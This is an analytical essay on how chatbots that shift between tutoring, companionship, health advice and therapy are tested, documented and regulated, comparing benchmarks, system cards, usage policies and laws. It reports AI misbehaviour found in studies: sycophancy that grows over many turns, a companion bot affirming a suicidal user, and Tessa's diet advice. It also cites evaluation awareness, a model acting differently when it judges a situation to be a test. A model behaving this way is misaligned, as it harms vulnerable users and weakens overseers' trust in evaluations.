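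Companies can also limit what they keep and share. Trusted Contact alerts include no chat details, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer cases involving an imminent threat to others. These limits reduce the harm from a false alarm but make mistakes harder to trace. If a company deletes its flags quickly, an auditor can't check how many were right.

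Consent is another answer, but it covers only part of the process. ChatGPT users choose whether to nominate a trusted contact, but Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the feature is hard to find. Someone already in crisis is unlikely to search the settings for it and then wait for a friend to accept an invitation.

An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona, an outside firm, handles the check and deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives only the user's date of birth or an age estimate. Users who verify their age are exempt from age prediction, so a single, more intrusive check replaces the continuing analysis of their habits. Techzine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic may also require identity checks for consumer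 accounts, and that some jurisdictions treat the resulting face data as biometric.

Companies publish so little about the results of their monitoring that it is hard to judge whether it justifies the loss of privacy. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the child-safety advocate Josh Golin asked how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each one. OpenAI could publish these figures, along with the share of alarms that reviewers confirm, without identifying any user.

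## Testing a model that changes roles

Outside researchers can hold thousands of conversations with a company's models and score the replies, though they can't see how often the company's alarms are right. Most of their published tests examine a single role in some detail, such as health advice, tutoring, companionship or crisis support, but don't measure what happens when a conversation moves from one role to another.

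### One test for each role

The best-known test of health advice is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each conversation comes with a rubric of criteria that add or subtract points, such as whether the reply sends the user to a doctor when it should. Frontier models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower.

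OpenAI followed this with HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' own questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and that GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 48.1%. Only 22% of the cases include a second user message. A good score is therefore mostly evidence that a model can answer a doctor's question, which is quite different from advising a frightened teenager.

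**Tutoring** has no dominant test. *TeachLM* (2025) reported that the industry had no standard for testing multi-turn tutoring. TutorBench, one of the larger tests, has 1,490 fixed prompts and 15,220 rubric items, by the count in *SIT-Eval* (2026), but no live dialogue. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) instead scores each tutor turn in a dialogue on whether the tutor recognizes a mistake, avoids giving away the answer, breaks down the next step, makes clear what to do and corrects the student in a suitable tone. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that the better models came close to expert human tutors in responding to the same math mistakes. That study is a year old and predates most of the models people now use.

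For **companionship**, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) provides 368 prompts covering 31 behaviors and classes each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested. These models, which included Claude-4 and o3-mini, are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) adapts the method to conversations in which a simulated user discloses personal matters over several turns.

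**Mental-health support** has the most developed tests. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has a model play 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. Each user holds two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested. A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each transcript, mostly yes-or-no, to rate whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Each chatbot's results form a grid of 20 percentages, which is informative but makes chatbots hard to rank.

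A more recent paper, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), compares 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and revised a rubric for it. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step toward help. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, 94.5% still offered some route to human help.

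The student's conversation would give these tests surprisingly little to score:

| Test | Turns it could score | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 6, and perhaps 7 | Good for turn 6, since the assistant explains panic attacks and suggests a parent or doctor |
| EduFair-Bench | 1, 2 and 8 | Depends on how well the assistant explains and corrects |
| INTIMA | 4 | Possibly companionship-reinforcing; turn 5 needs a memory that a single prompt can't supply |
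| VERA-MH | None | "Not relevant", because she says nothing that suggests suicide risk |

### Why separate passes don't add up

Testing a model in a single role estimates how often it fails when a conversation starts in that role, but the student reaches the therapy exercise after six turns about other things. Even if earlier turns have no effect, the chance of at least one failure grows with each role. A model that fails 1% of the time in each of five roles will fail at least once in about 4.9% of conversations that pass through all five, if the failures are independent. If earlier turns do have an effect, the single-role scores don't limit how large it could be.

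The rubrics also leave gaps between them, so a model could pass both tests and still ignore a student's personal troubles. Suppose the student had said in the middle of a problem that she had no friends, and the assistant had just set the next quadratic. None of EduFair-Bench's five measures would penalize this, and there would be no suicide risk for VERA-MH to assess. Both omissions make sense for specialized tests.

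A reply can suit one role and be dangerous in another. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association launched Tessa, a chatbot meant to support people with eating disorders. According to *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Tessa began steering users toward cutting calories and monitoring their weight, and eventually went offline. Some of that advice might have scored well if Tessa had been tested as a weight-loss coach.

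The closest current evidence on role shifts comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most would help with farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies both recommended support and supplied the requested text. A model that is able to act as a counselor can apparently still handle the next request as a writing assistant.

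### What happens over many turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared 15 models on six tasks, giving them either complete instructions at once or the details spread over several turns. The models did 39% worse on average when the details were spread out, mostly because they became less reliable. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still show the gap, though its training method brought small models back to 92–100% of their single-turn performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to misread intentions rather than lost ability. If this is right, role shifts should be a particular risk, because a user who moves from asking about algebra to talking about loneliness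 has changed what she wants without saying so. But each conversation in these experiments keeps to one task, and a complete new request might cause less trouble than instructions that arrive in pieces.

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 mid-conversation task switches across five datasets and found that many significantly worsened performance. The models it tested are long out of date, and it switched tasks rather than social roles, but it is the closest precedent for a role-shift test.

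Longer conversations can also make models more sycophantic. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave in to users 2–3% of the time in single-turn tests and 5.7–8.7% in multi-turn tests. Fake evidence from the user made models more likely to give in during a single turn but less likely over several turns. Single-turn tests can therefore mislead about both the size and direction of an effect.

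*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model that has yielded once often keeps seeking agreement in later turns. A student who talked a model into accepting a wrong answer while it was tutoring her might then find it easier to convince the same model, now acting as a health adviser, that she doesn't need a doctor. Nobody seems to have tested that sequence. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, but it measures sycophancy rather than role shifts.

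*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests whether models reinforce delusions, using 16 cases of 12 turns each in which a simulated user's beliefs escalate. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) extends this to 16 turns and 30 invented users, and varies distress separately from delusion. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers tried to make a small Gemini model misbehave in 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation. Fifteen showed sycophancy, ten emotional dependency and ten reinforcement of psychosis. These results show that a model that passes conventional single-turn refusal tests can fail badly later in a conversation, but they don't estimate the risk to ordinary users, since the testers were looking for failures in a single model.

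Sometimes a model makes the mistake of staying in a role when it should change. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a companion chatbot that kept playing a friend and affirming what a simulated user said as the user disclosed suicidal plans. Ting and colleagues suspect that AI is generally too rigid. In 7,515 support conversations, they labeled what the supporter was doing, such as exploring a problem or giving directions. The label changed between consecutive turns 62% of the time when both speakers were human but only 36% of the time in human–AI conversations. The 36% figure is weak evidence about chatbots because the largest human–AI dataset paired human counselors with clients whose lines a model had rewritten.

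### How a role-shift test could work

No published test appears to score role shifts directly. The following design is an illustration of how one could.

A model that can act as a tutor, friend, health adviser, therapist or customer-service agent can make 20 ordered shifts, because it can move from each of the five roles to any of the other four. Two shifts in a row give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 possible paths, including those that return to the first role, as when the student goes back to algebra.

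The quantity to measure is the carry-over effect. For a shift from role *a* to role *b*, it is

$$C_{a \to b} = P(\text{failure in } b \mid \text{after } a) - P(\text{failure in } b \mid \text{fresh start})$$

If an assistant mishandled therapy requests 2% of the time in a new chat and 5% of the time after tutoring in the same chat, the carry-over effect would be three percentage points. The effect could also be negative, for example if acting as a health adviser first made a model more careful as a therapist.

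Both groups of conversations should end with the same request, such as the one in turn 7, and must give the model the same facts. By turn 7, the conversation has revealed that the student is in grade 11 and lonely. In a fresh chat, the user should state these details in the opening message, because leaving them out would make the problem easier or harder. A third group should reach the request after neutral text as long as the tutoring, to separate the effect of length from that of the role shift. Ding and colleagues used this kind of control.

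The number of conversations depends on how rare the failures are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 1% of the time, a tester needs *n* conversations such that

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n \ge 0.95$$

which gives *n* ≈ 300. Covering the 20 shifts and the five fresh starts would take 7,500 conversations, and the 80 three-role paths another 24,000.

Measuring a carry-over effect is much harder than seeing a failure. Distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%, with the usual statistical thresholds and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 2,300 conversations in each group. For 25 groups, that is about 57,500 conversations, not counting the neutral-text controls.

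This would be affordable for a large company. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one provider on VERA-MH costs around $220 for 200 conversations, or $1.10 per conversation. At that rate, the smaller version would cost about $8,000 per model and the larger one about $63,000. A university group could start with the eight shifts that end in health advice or therapy, where failures probably do the most harm.

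### Simulated users and model graders

A test of this size would need a model to play the user, and such models don't behave quite like people. Belli and colleagues' early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Better instructions helped, but the team points out that there is no agreed baseline for judging whether a conversation is realistic. Ting and colleagues found that simulated help-seekers steered conversations toward solutions more than people did. In a role-shift test, such a user might ask for a therapy exercise right away, whereas a real teenager would hint at her problem and go back to algebra twice before asking.

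To make its simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it from their users' chats. The test must also match the product being assessed. VERA-MH deliberately ignores pop-ups and escalation to humans. It also treats each conversation independently, so it could not reproduce turn 5, where the assistant recalls last week's falling-out.

Model graders add their own errors. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran an open OpenAI model on HealthBench with a different grader from the one OpenAI uses, and the score was 6.9 points higher, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased OpenAI's own score for it by only 4.6 points. In tutoring, *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) cites a study in which one grader's marks correlated poorly, and often negatively, with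 human marks.

Graders agree much more when the questions are narrow. Rein and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their panel of three models scored 0.73 against individual clinicians, who scored 0.64 against one another. But when the team asked clinicians to label safety turn by turn, the clinicians' agreement fell to about 0.03, and the team withdrew its measure of how replies worsened over a conversation. A role-shift test should therefore ask specific questions about the reply after the shift. Asking graders, whether models or people, to find the turn where things went wrong would probably produce noise.

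Published tests can also become training targets. Spring Health, the mental-health company that co-led VERA-MH, ran the test on its own tool, which helps members prepare for a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the score rose from 76 to 82 out of 100 after the team worked on the weaknesses it had found. The tool may well be safer, but the test's invented users are fixed and public, so part of such a gain could come from a better fit to the test.

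### When roles call for different answers

Even a perfect grader needs a standard for each role, and those standards can conflict. A good tutor might answer in 40 words and leave the next step to the student, while a counselor needs more patience. On DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher, and the top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. Adjusting for length dropped that model from first place to seventh, although some of the extra words were presumably useful, such as the name of a crisis line. If a role-shift test used a similar rubric after a tutoring session, a model that stayed brief would appear to show carry-over, even if the student wanted a short reply.

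Experts on companionship and on suicide prevention may also disagree about the same sentence. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, contrary to clinical best practice. INTIMA, however, counts efforts to keep a user engaged as reinforcing companionship. "Do you want to tell me more?" could therefore count in a model's favor in the suicide-risk evaluation and against it on INTIMA. Warmth raises a similar problem, and *FIGS* (2026) is an attempt to measure sycophancy without penalizing empathy.

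The student's request for another quadratic in turn 8 is harder still. A teacher would probably set one, while a clinician might first want to ask about the panic attacks again. The testers could have teachers and clinicians write criteria, count a reply as a failure only if both groups reject it, and publish the replies they disagree on separately. This would miss some real failures, but it would keep the testers from treating one profession's preferences as a safety standard for the other.

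### Labels for the results

Role labels are useful for choosing test scenarios and experts, since math teachers should judge tutoring and clinicians should judge crisis support. They are less useful for certifying a general-purpose model, because "safe as a tutor" would describe a model that remains a tutor throughout a conversation, and the model the student used that evening changed roles.

Behavior labels are easier to apply across roles. Transluce scored 14 behaviors, and a tester can look for each of them in any conversation. But some behaviors, such as inviting the user to keep talking, are faults only in certain contexts.

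The main results are best labeled by type of harm, because ignoring a suicidal user is a failure whether the assistant was acting as a tutor or a therapist. The test still has to include roles in which the harm can be mistaken for something harmless. Chatbots tested by the company Mpathic did worse on eating disorders than on explicit suicide risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Some of the warning signs were talk about dieting, discipline or fitness, which a test limited to therapy sessions could easily leave out.

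User groups are most useful for dividing up those results. Rein and colleagues found that average scores were almost the same for users under 18 (70.7%) and adults (71.0%). This is mildly reassuring, but their rubrics asked for largely the same resources for both groups, so the scores don't measure whether an answer that would help an adult was right for a 16-year-old.

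## What system cards and usage policies say about roles

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2018 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with every trained model. Besides test results, this model card would list the intended uses and users, and the uses the developer considered out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list. The paper's two sample cards covered single-task models, a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments.

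Today's system cards descend from that proposal, but the intended-use field is hard to fill in for a general-purpose model. A developer can list nearly every use, which doesn't show which ones it tested, or only the uses it wants to sell. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* is an example of the second approach, listing coding, agents, scientific research, data analysis, finance and design. It omits tutoring, companionship and health advice, although Anthropic's own study found that about 6% of Claude conversations ask for personal guidance. The list isn't dishonest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the model as designed for "the most daunting technical challenges". But ordinary paying subscribers can select the model, and nothing on the page would lead them to expect that it won't discuss panic attacks.

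### How the companies sort their safety results

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the first days of September 2026 and have since released successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Anthropic has kept its main headings in the newer card, judging by *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through it section by section. The Google card in the table is for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a generation before Gemini 4.

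| Results sorted by | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Coding, computer use and browsing by agents | Browsing, workplace tasks and connected plugins | Intended uses listed, without safety results for each |
| Harm | 16 policy areas, plus sections on self-harm and disordered eating | Categories such as self-harm and violence | Policy violations in text and image tests |
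| Behavior | Honesty, misleading users, character traits | Emotional reliance, needless refusals | Tone, needless refusals |
| Dangerous capability | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | Mainly cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research |
| User's age | None; the consumer app is for adults | Six tests for users under 18 | Child-safety thresholds, without scores |

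Only the first row concerns use, and it covers mostly technical work. None of the three companies has a heading for tutoring, companionship or therapy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards do cover health, but as an ability measured by HealthBench scores.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the heading "Child safety" covers requests to exploit or abuse children, such as asking for grooming tactics, but not how the model treats a lonely 16-year-old user. OpenAI does test this, because it allows teenagers to use ChatGPT.

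Sorting results by harm also spreads the evidence about a single role across different categories. In conversations about disordered eating, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the new model was less likely to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. Anthropic therefore reports this finding under disordered eating, although it is about the closest the safety results come to covering companionship.

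### One message or a whole conversation

Anthropic publishes separate, and very different, scores for single messages and whole conversations. In its multi-turn tests, staff experts write a description of a user, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran each test on the bare model that developers get through the API (the interface for building other products), and again with the instructions it uses on claude.ai, its consumer app.

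| Fable 5.1 test | Bare model | With claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversation | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Disordered eating, single message | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Disordered eating, conversation | Expert review, no score | Expert review, no score |
| Child safety, conversation | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

More replies mean more chances to fail, but a conversation with 20 independent replies would still pass about 87% of the time if each reply had a 99.3% chance of passing. The rest of the drop could come from harder scenarios, stricter grading or a real weakness in long conversations. The last explanation has some support from Anthropic's reviewers, who found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

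The sample is small. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points around 60% implies about 50 independent conversations. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 54%, so the apparent improvement is well within the margin of error, and Anthropic calls the two models comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also describes mental-health results in its summary as comparable to those of Opus 5.

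The same model scores 60% in one column and 94% in the other, where Anthropic has added its own instructions, and that gap is too large to be noise. A company that builds a homework app on the API writes its own instructions, so its product might score anywhere in that range, or lower if those instructions make matters worse. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards. Neither column includes the live classifiers that Anthropic runs in production.

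The written findings are in some ways more useful than the scores because they describe behavior the scores don't show. Fable 5.1 asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did. It also tended to accept that self-harm can bring relief, and sometimes endorsed a user's fears about seeking help, even while advising against self-harm. Anthropic added a line to the claude.ai instructions to counter the first habit, but this helped only partly.

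### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. Other models grade ChatGPT's replies for breaches of the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A companion test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-5 that month raised the share of replies that followed the rules from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence, from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide.

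The low starting scores don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The old model was bound to score poorly, which left a new one plenty of room to improve. The 97% also isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT behaves well with lonely people. The real rate could be higher, because the test cases are hard, or lower, because developers had those failures in mind when they trained the update.

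The tests do cover long conversations. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its mental-health and reliance tests are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models in the earlier turns, so the new model has to break a pattern that it appears to have set itself. Anthropic has run a similar test, in which a model takes over a real conversation that has already gone wrong. Both are good tests of recovery, but they don't reproduce the student's conversation, in which the earlier turns were harmless and about algebra.

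OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests on self-harm and violence in which the model has to recognize danger from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. Astra improved on all of them. It also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six tests for users under 18, which cover emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The biggest gains were on the tests for eating disorders and for restricted goods and activities.

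OpenAI scored those six tests with its protections for minors on, so the results apply only to teenagers whom ChatGPT has recognized as teenagers. If its age prediction failed to identify the student as a minor, she would get the adult model, which has no matching results.

### Usage policies and the business customer

Companies come closest to classifying by use in their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 lists legal advice, insurance and health care among its high-risk uses. When a business uses a model to advise consumers in one of these areas, a qualified professional must review the advice first, and the business must disclose that it used AI.

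The health entry includes therapy and mental health but excludes wellness advice on topics such as stress and sleep, so it has the same problem as the FDA's line between wellness and treatment. Suppose a tutoring company had built the student's app on Claude. If turn 7 counts as help with stress, the company has no extra requirements to meet. If it counts as therapy, a professional would have to approve each reply before the student saw it, which is hardly possible in a live chat. In practice, the company would have to block the exercise or hope that it counts as wellness. The entry on academic testing is easier to apply because it covers bodies that run admissions or certification exams, and the practice test in turn 2 is neither kind of exam.

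OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids all users of its services from using them for tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids automating high-stakes decisions in education, employment and several other areas without human review. Some users thought the rule on advice meant that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, but OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behavior hadn't changed. ChatGPT therefore continued to serve a use that the policy restricted, at least by providing general information. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, has a similar rule on automated decisions and also bars misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health and law.

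The policies cover companionship less fully. When OpenAI opened its store for custom chatbots in January 2024, it banned those dedicated to romantic companionship. The rule applied to a chatbot's purpose, so it didn't cover a user who formed a friendship with ChatGPT itself.

A usage policy works best when a business customer offers the developer's model to the public, because the developer can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Anthropic requires such customers to adopt additional safeguards if their products serve minors. This arrangement makes little sense for the student, because her app comes from the company that trained the model and there is no business customer to hold responsible. It would be absurd to enforce a ban on unlicensed therapy against the teenager who asked for it, so her protection has to come from the model or the app.

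### Instructions to the model when the subject changes

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave, in documents called the Model Spec and the constitution, respectively. Under both, a business's instructions generally take priority over a user's, within limits set by the model's developer.

In a 2024 example from the Model Spec, a business has told a model to tutor a student without giving away answers. When the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep tutoring. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution covers requests that the business didn't foresee, where Claude has to guess what falls within the spirit of its instructions. For example, if a customer-service assistant for a software product gets a general coding question, it can usually help, because the business would probably want it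 to.

This is sensible for coding questions, but guessing what the business wants is harder in turn 4. A tutoring company may want its assistant to comfort a sad student, or may be alarmed by the legal risk. Whatever the business wants, the constitution says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. The student's messages don't indicate a risk to life. In the sample conversation, no outside business has limited the assistant's job, so it would help her with algebra, then with her loneliness, then with algebra again.

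The rules on relationships are more definite and apply in every role. Astra shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with a user of any age. With teenagers, it also shouldn't present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should point those who need support toward parents, teachers or counselors. The assistant's advice in turn 6 to tell a parent or a doctor fits these rules well. Its question in turn 4 about how long she has felt alone would probably be acceptable too, although New York's new act probably prohibits it. Anthropic's constitution similarly lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to.

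A published rule is only evidence of what a company wants. It is more informative when the company also publishes a test of it, as OpenAI does for emotional reliance.

### What a regulator could learn about the student's conversation

A regulator could learn a fair amount from the two September cards about what would have happened if the student had mentioned suicide, but she didn't, and the cards contain much less about what she did discuss. Neither company's safety results show whether the model marks algebra fairly in turn 2 or places students too low in turn 3, since a wrong course recommendation isn't on any list of harms. HealthBench is relevant to turn 6. For turn 7, Anthropic states that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition", which might help the company under device law but doesn't show how well Claude leads a cognitive behavioral exercise.

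The regulator would also want to know whether starting with algebra changes the replies in turns 4 to 7, and whether the memory function makes those replies more intimate. The companies could test both, but they don't break down the results in these cards that way.

Comparing models over time is also difficult. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the September 2026 card, Opus 5 scored 69% without instructions. The lower score doesn't show that Claude got worse, because Anthropic revises its tests between releases, and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Regulators can still compare the models within one table, but it is hard for them to tell whether the industry is improving.

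The companies also do nearly all of this testing themselves, and mistakes can be hard to spot from outside. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has reviewed system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability (described in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but it didn't rerun the tests.

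A newer worry is that models can tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2) treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The audit is separate from the mental-health tests, but those also use simulated users. A model that recognizes that a teenager is simulated might be more careful with her than with a real one.

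### Reporting by harm or by use

A user can be in crisis whatever role the model is playing, and developers have other good reasons to sort results by harm. A list of uses would be out of date within months, and testing the most popular ones could miss rare but serious dangers. Harm categories also match the rules the model has to follow, so a developer can tell from a bad score which rule to work on. OpenAI takes many of its cases from real conversations, so uses nobody planned for can still enter the tests.

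The opposing case goes back to Mitchell and colleagues, who held that a score means little unless the reader knows which people and setting it applies to. Fable 5.1's 60% may hardly matter for a coding tool used by professional engineers, because few of them will bring up self-harm, but it would be a reason not to launch a homework app with a million teenage users. A harm-based card gives the same number for both and doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

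I find the critics more convincing on this point, though they needn't ask for results on every use.

Anthropic already reports results for two configurations, and the 34-point gap between them shows how much the configuration matters. It could add a third, with instructions like those in a homework app for teenagers, and start some of the conversations with algebra. Customers write many different instructions, so the result wouldn't establish how any particular product behaves, but it would give a tutoring company some idea of how much its own instructions need to change the model's behavior.

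## Rules that do not depend on the use

A regulator can avoid deciding what a chatbot is for by attaching duties to something else, such as the model's capability, the number of users, how the company handles risk, or an injury. Under any of these rules, the student's assistant would have the same status at turn 1 as at turn 7. But anyone applying such a rule usually still has to ask what people do with the product, because the danger depends on how they use it.

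### Capability: the EU's model tiers

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. A model counts as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how its provider sells it. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

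The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This is a rough measure of capability, but a company can work it out before anyone has used the model. The European Commission can also place a model in this tier on other grounds, including its number of registered users.

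A provider can't assess these risks without imagining uses. The EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the student's conversation, but an assistant that sympathizes with a lonely teenager isn't obviously manipulating her.

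Capability is also a poor guide to emotional harm. Helping to design a weapon takes an advanced model, but a companion app that tells a teenager it missed her could run on a small model far below the threshold. A coding model that nobody confides in could be well above it. The tiers make sense for the dangers they were mainly written for, but they would be a bad substitute for rules on companionship.

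Article 50 of the Act applies much more widely. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest. Providers have this duty whether the system acts as a tutor or a companion. The duty does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, given the circumstances and "the context of use". A chat window in a well-known AI app may need no notice, but the same model answering a clinic's phone in a human voice probably does. The student already knows that she is talking to software, so Article 50 would not change her conversation.

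### Scale: Utah's million-user threshold

Utah's HB 286 would have applied partly on the basis of audience size. A January version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defines a "covered chatbot" as a service that holds humanlike conversations, is foreseeably likely to attract minors and has at least a million monthly users. The company behind it would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan, use third parties to assess the risks, and publish summaries of its assessments before adding a new or substantially modified model. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 15 days. Penalties would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

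The argument for a threshold is that a written plan costs about as much for a small product as for a large one and protects fewer people. But users of small products are no safer than users of large ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 came to serious harm each month. A chatbot with a million users would harm ten people a month and fall under the bill. Ten chatbots with 500,000 users each would harm 50 people a month in total, and the bill would cover none of those chatbots.

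Besides having enough users, a company had duties only if it had used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had annual revenue of at least $500 million. A homework company that rented its model from OpenAI could therefore have had five million teenage users and no duty to write a plan. The company that provides the student's assistant trained the model itself, so the duties could have applied to it, but only if it met all three thresholds.

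The bill's definition of risk still depends on the chatbot's role. A child safety risk is a foreseeable risk that the chatbot will do something that would count, if a human did it, as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress to a minor. But people judge recklessness partly by the human's job. Going back to quadratics after hearing about panic attacks might be reckless for a therapist but only unhelpful for a math tutor. An assessor applying the definition to turn 8 would have to decide which of these humans the assistant resembled.

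None of this decided whether the bill passed. In a February 12 memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House called it "an unfixable bill" that went against the administration's AI agenda. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), the memo gave no legal reasons. Days later, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote.

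### Making companies find and manage the risks

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose models to Swiss army knives. A model with so many uses can cause many unrelated problems, and a regulator can't foresee them all well enough to prescribe a safe design. A performance standard, which sets a result and leaves the method to the company, also requires a problem that can be defined and measured. For example, a model that takes restaurant orders might have to meet an accuracy target, but that target would offer little protection once customers started asking the model about life-threatening allergies.

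They therefore favor management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify its product's risks, plan how to control them, test whether the plan works and revise it. Government inspectors or outside auditors review this work. Companies generally know more than regulators about how people use their products, and this approach requires them to act on that knowledge.

Here use matters a great deal, but the company studies it instead of the legislature defining it. A rule based on stated purpose gives the maker of the student's assistant a reason not to look closely at conversations like hers. A management duty would require the company to find out that students who come for algebra sometimes stay to talk about their friends, and to act on the risks. That is a considerable advantage when a product's uses keep changing. But the approach depends on enforcement. Coglianese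 and Crum warn that companies' efforts may slacken without constant attention from regulators, who will need money, technical tools and skilled staff.

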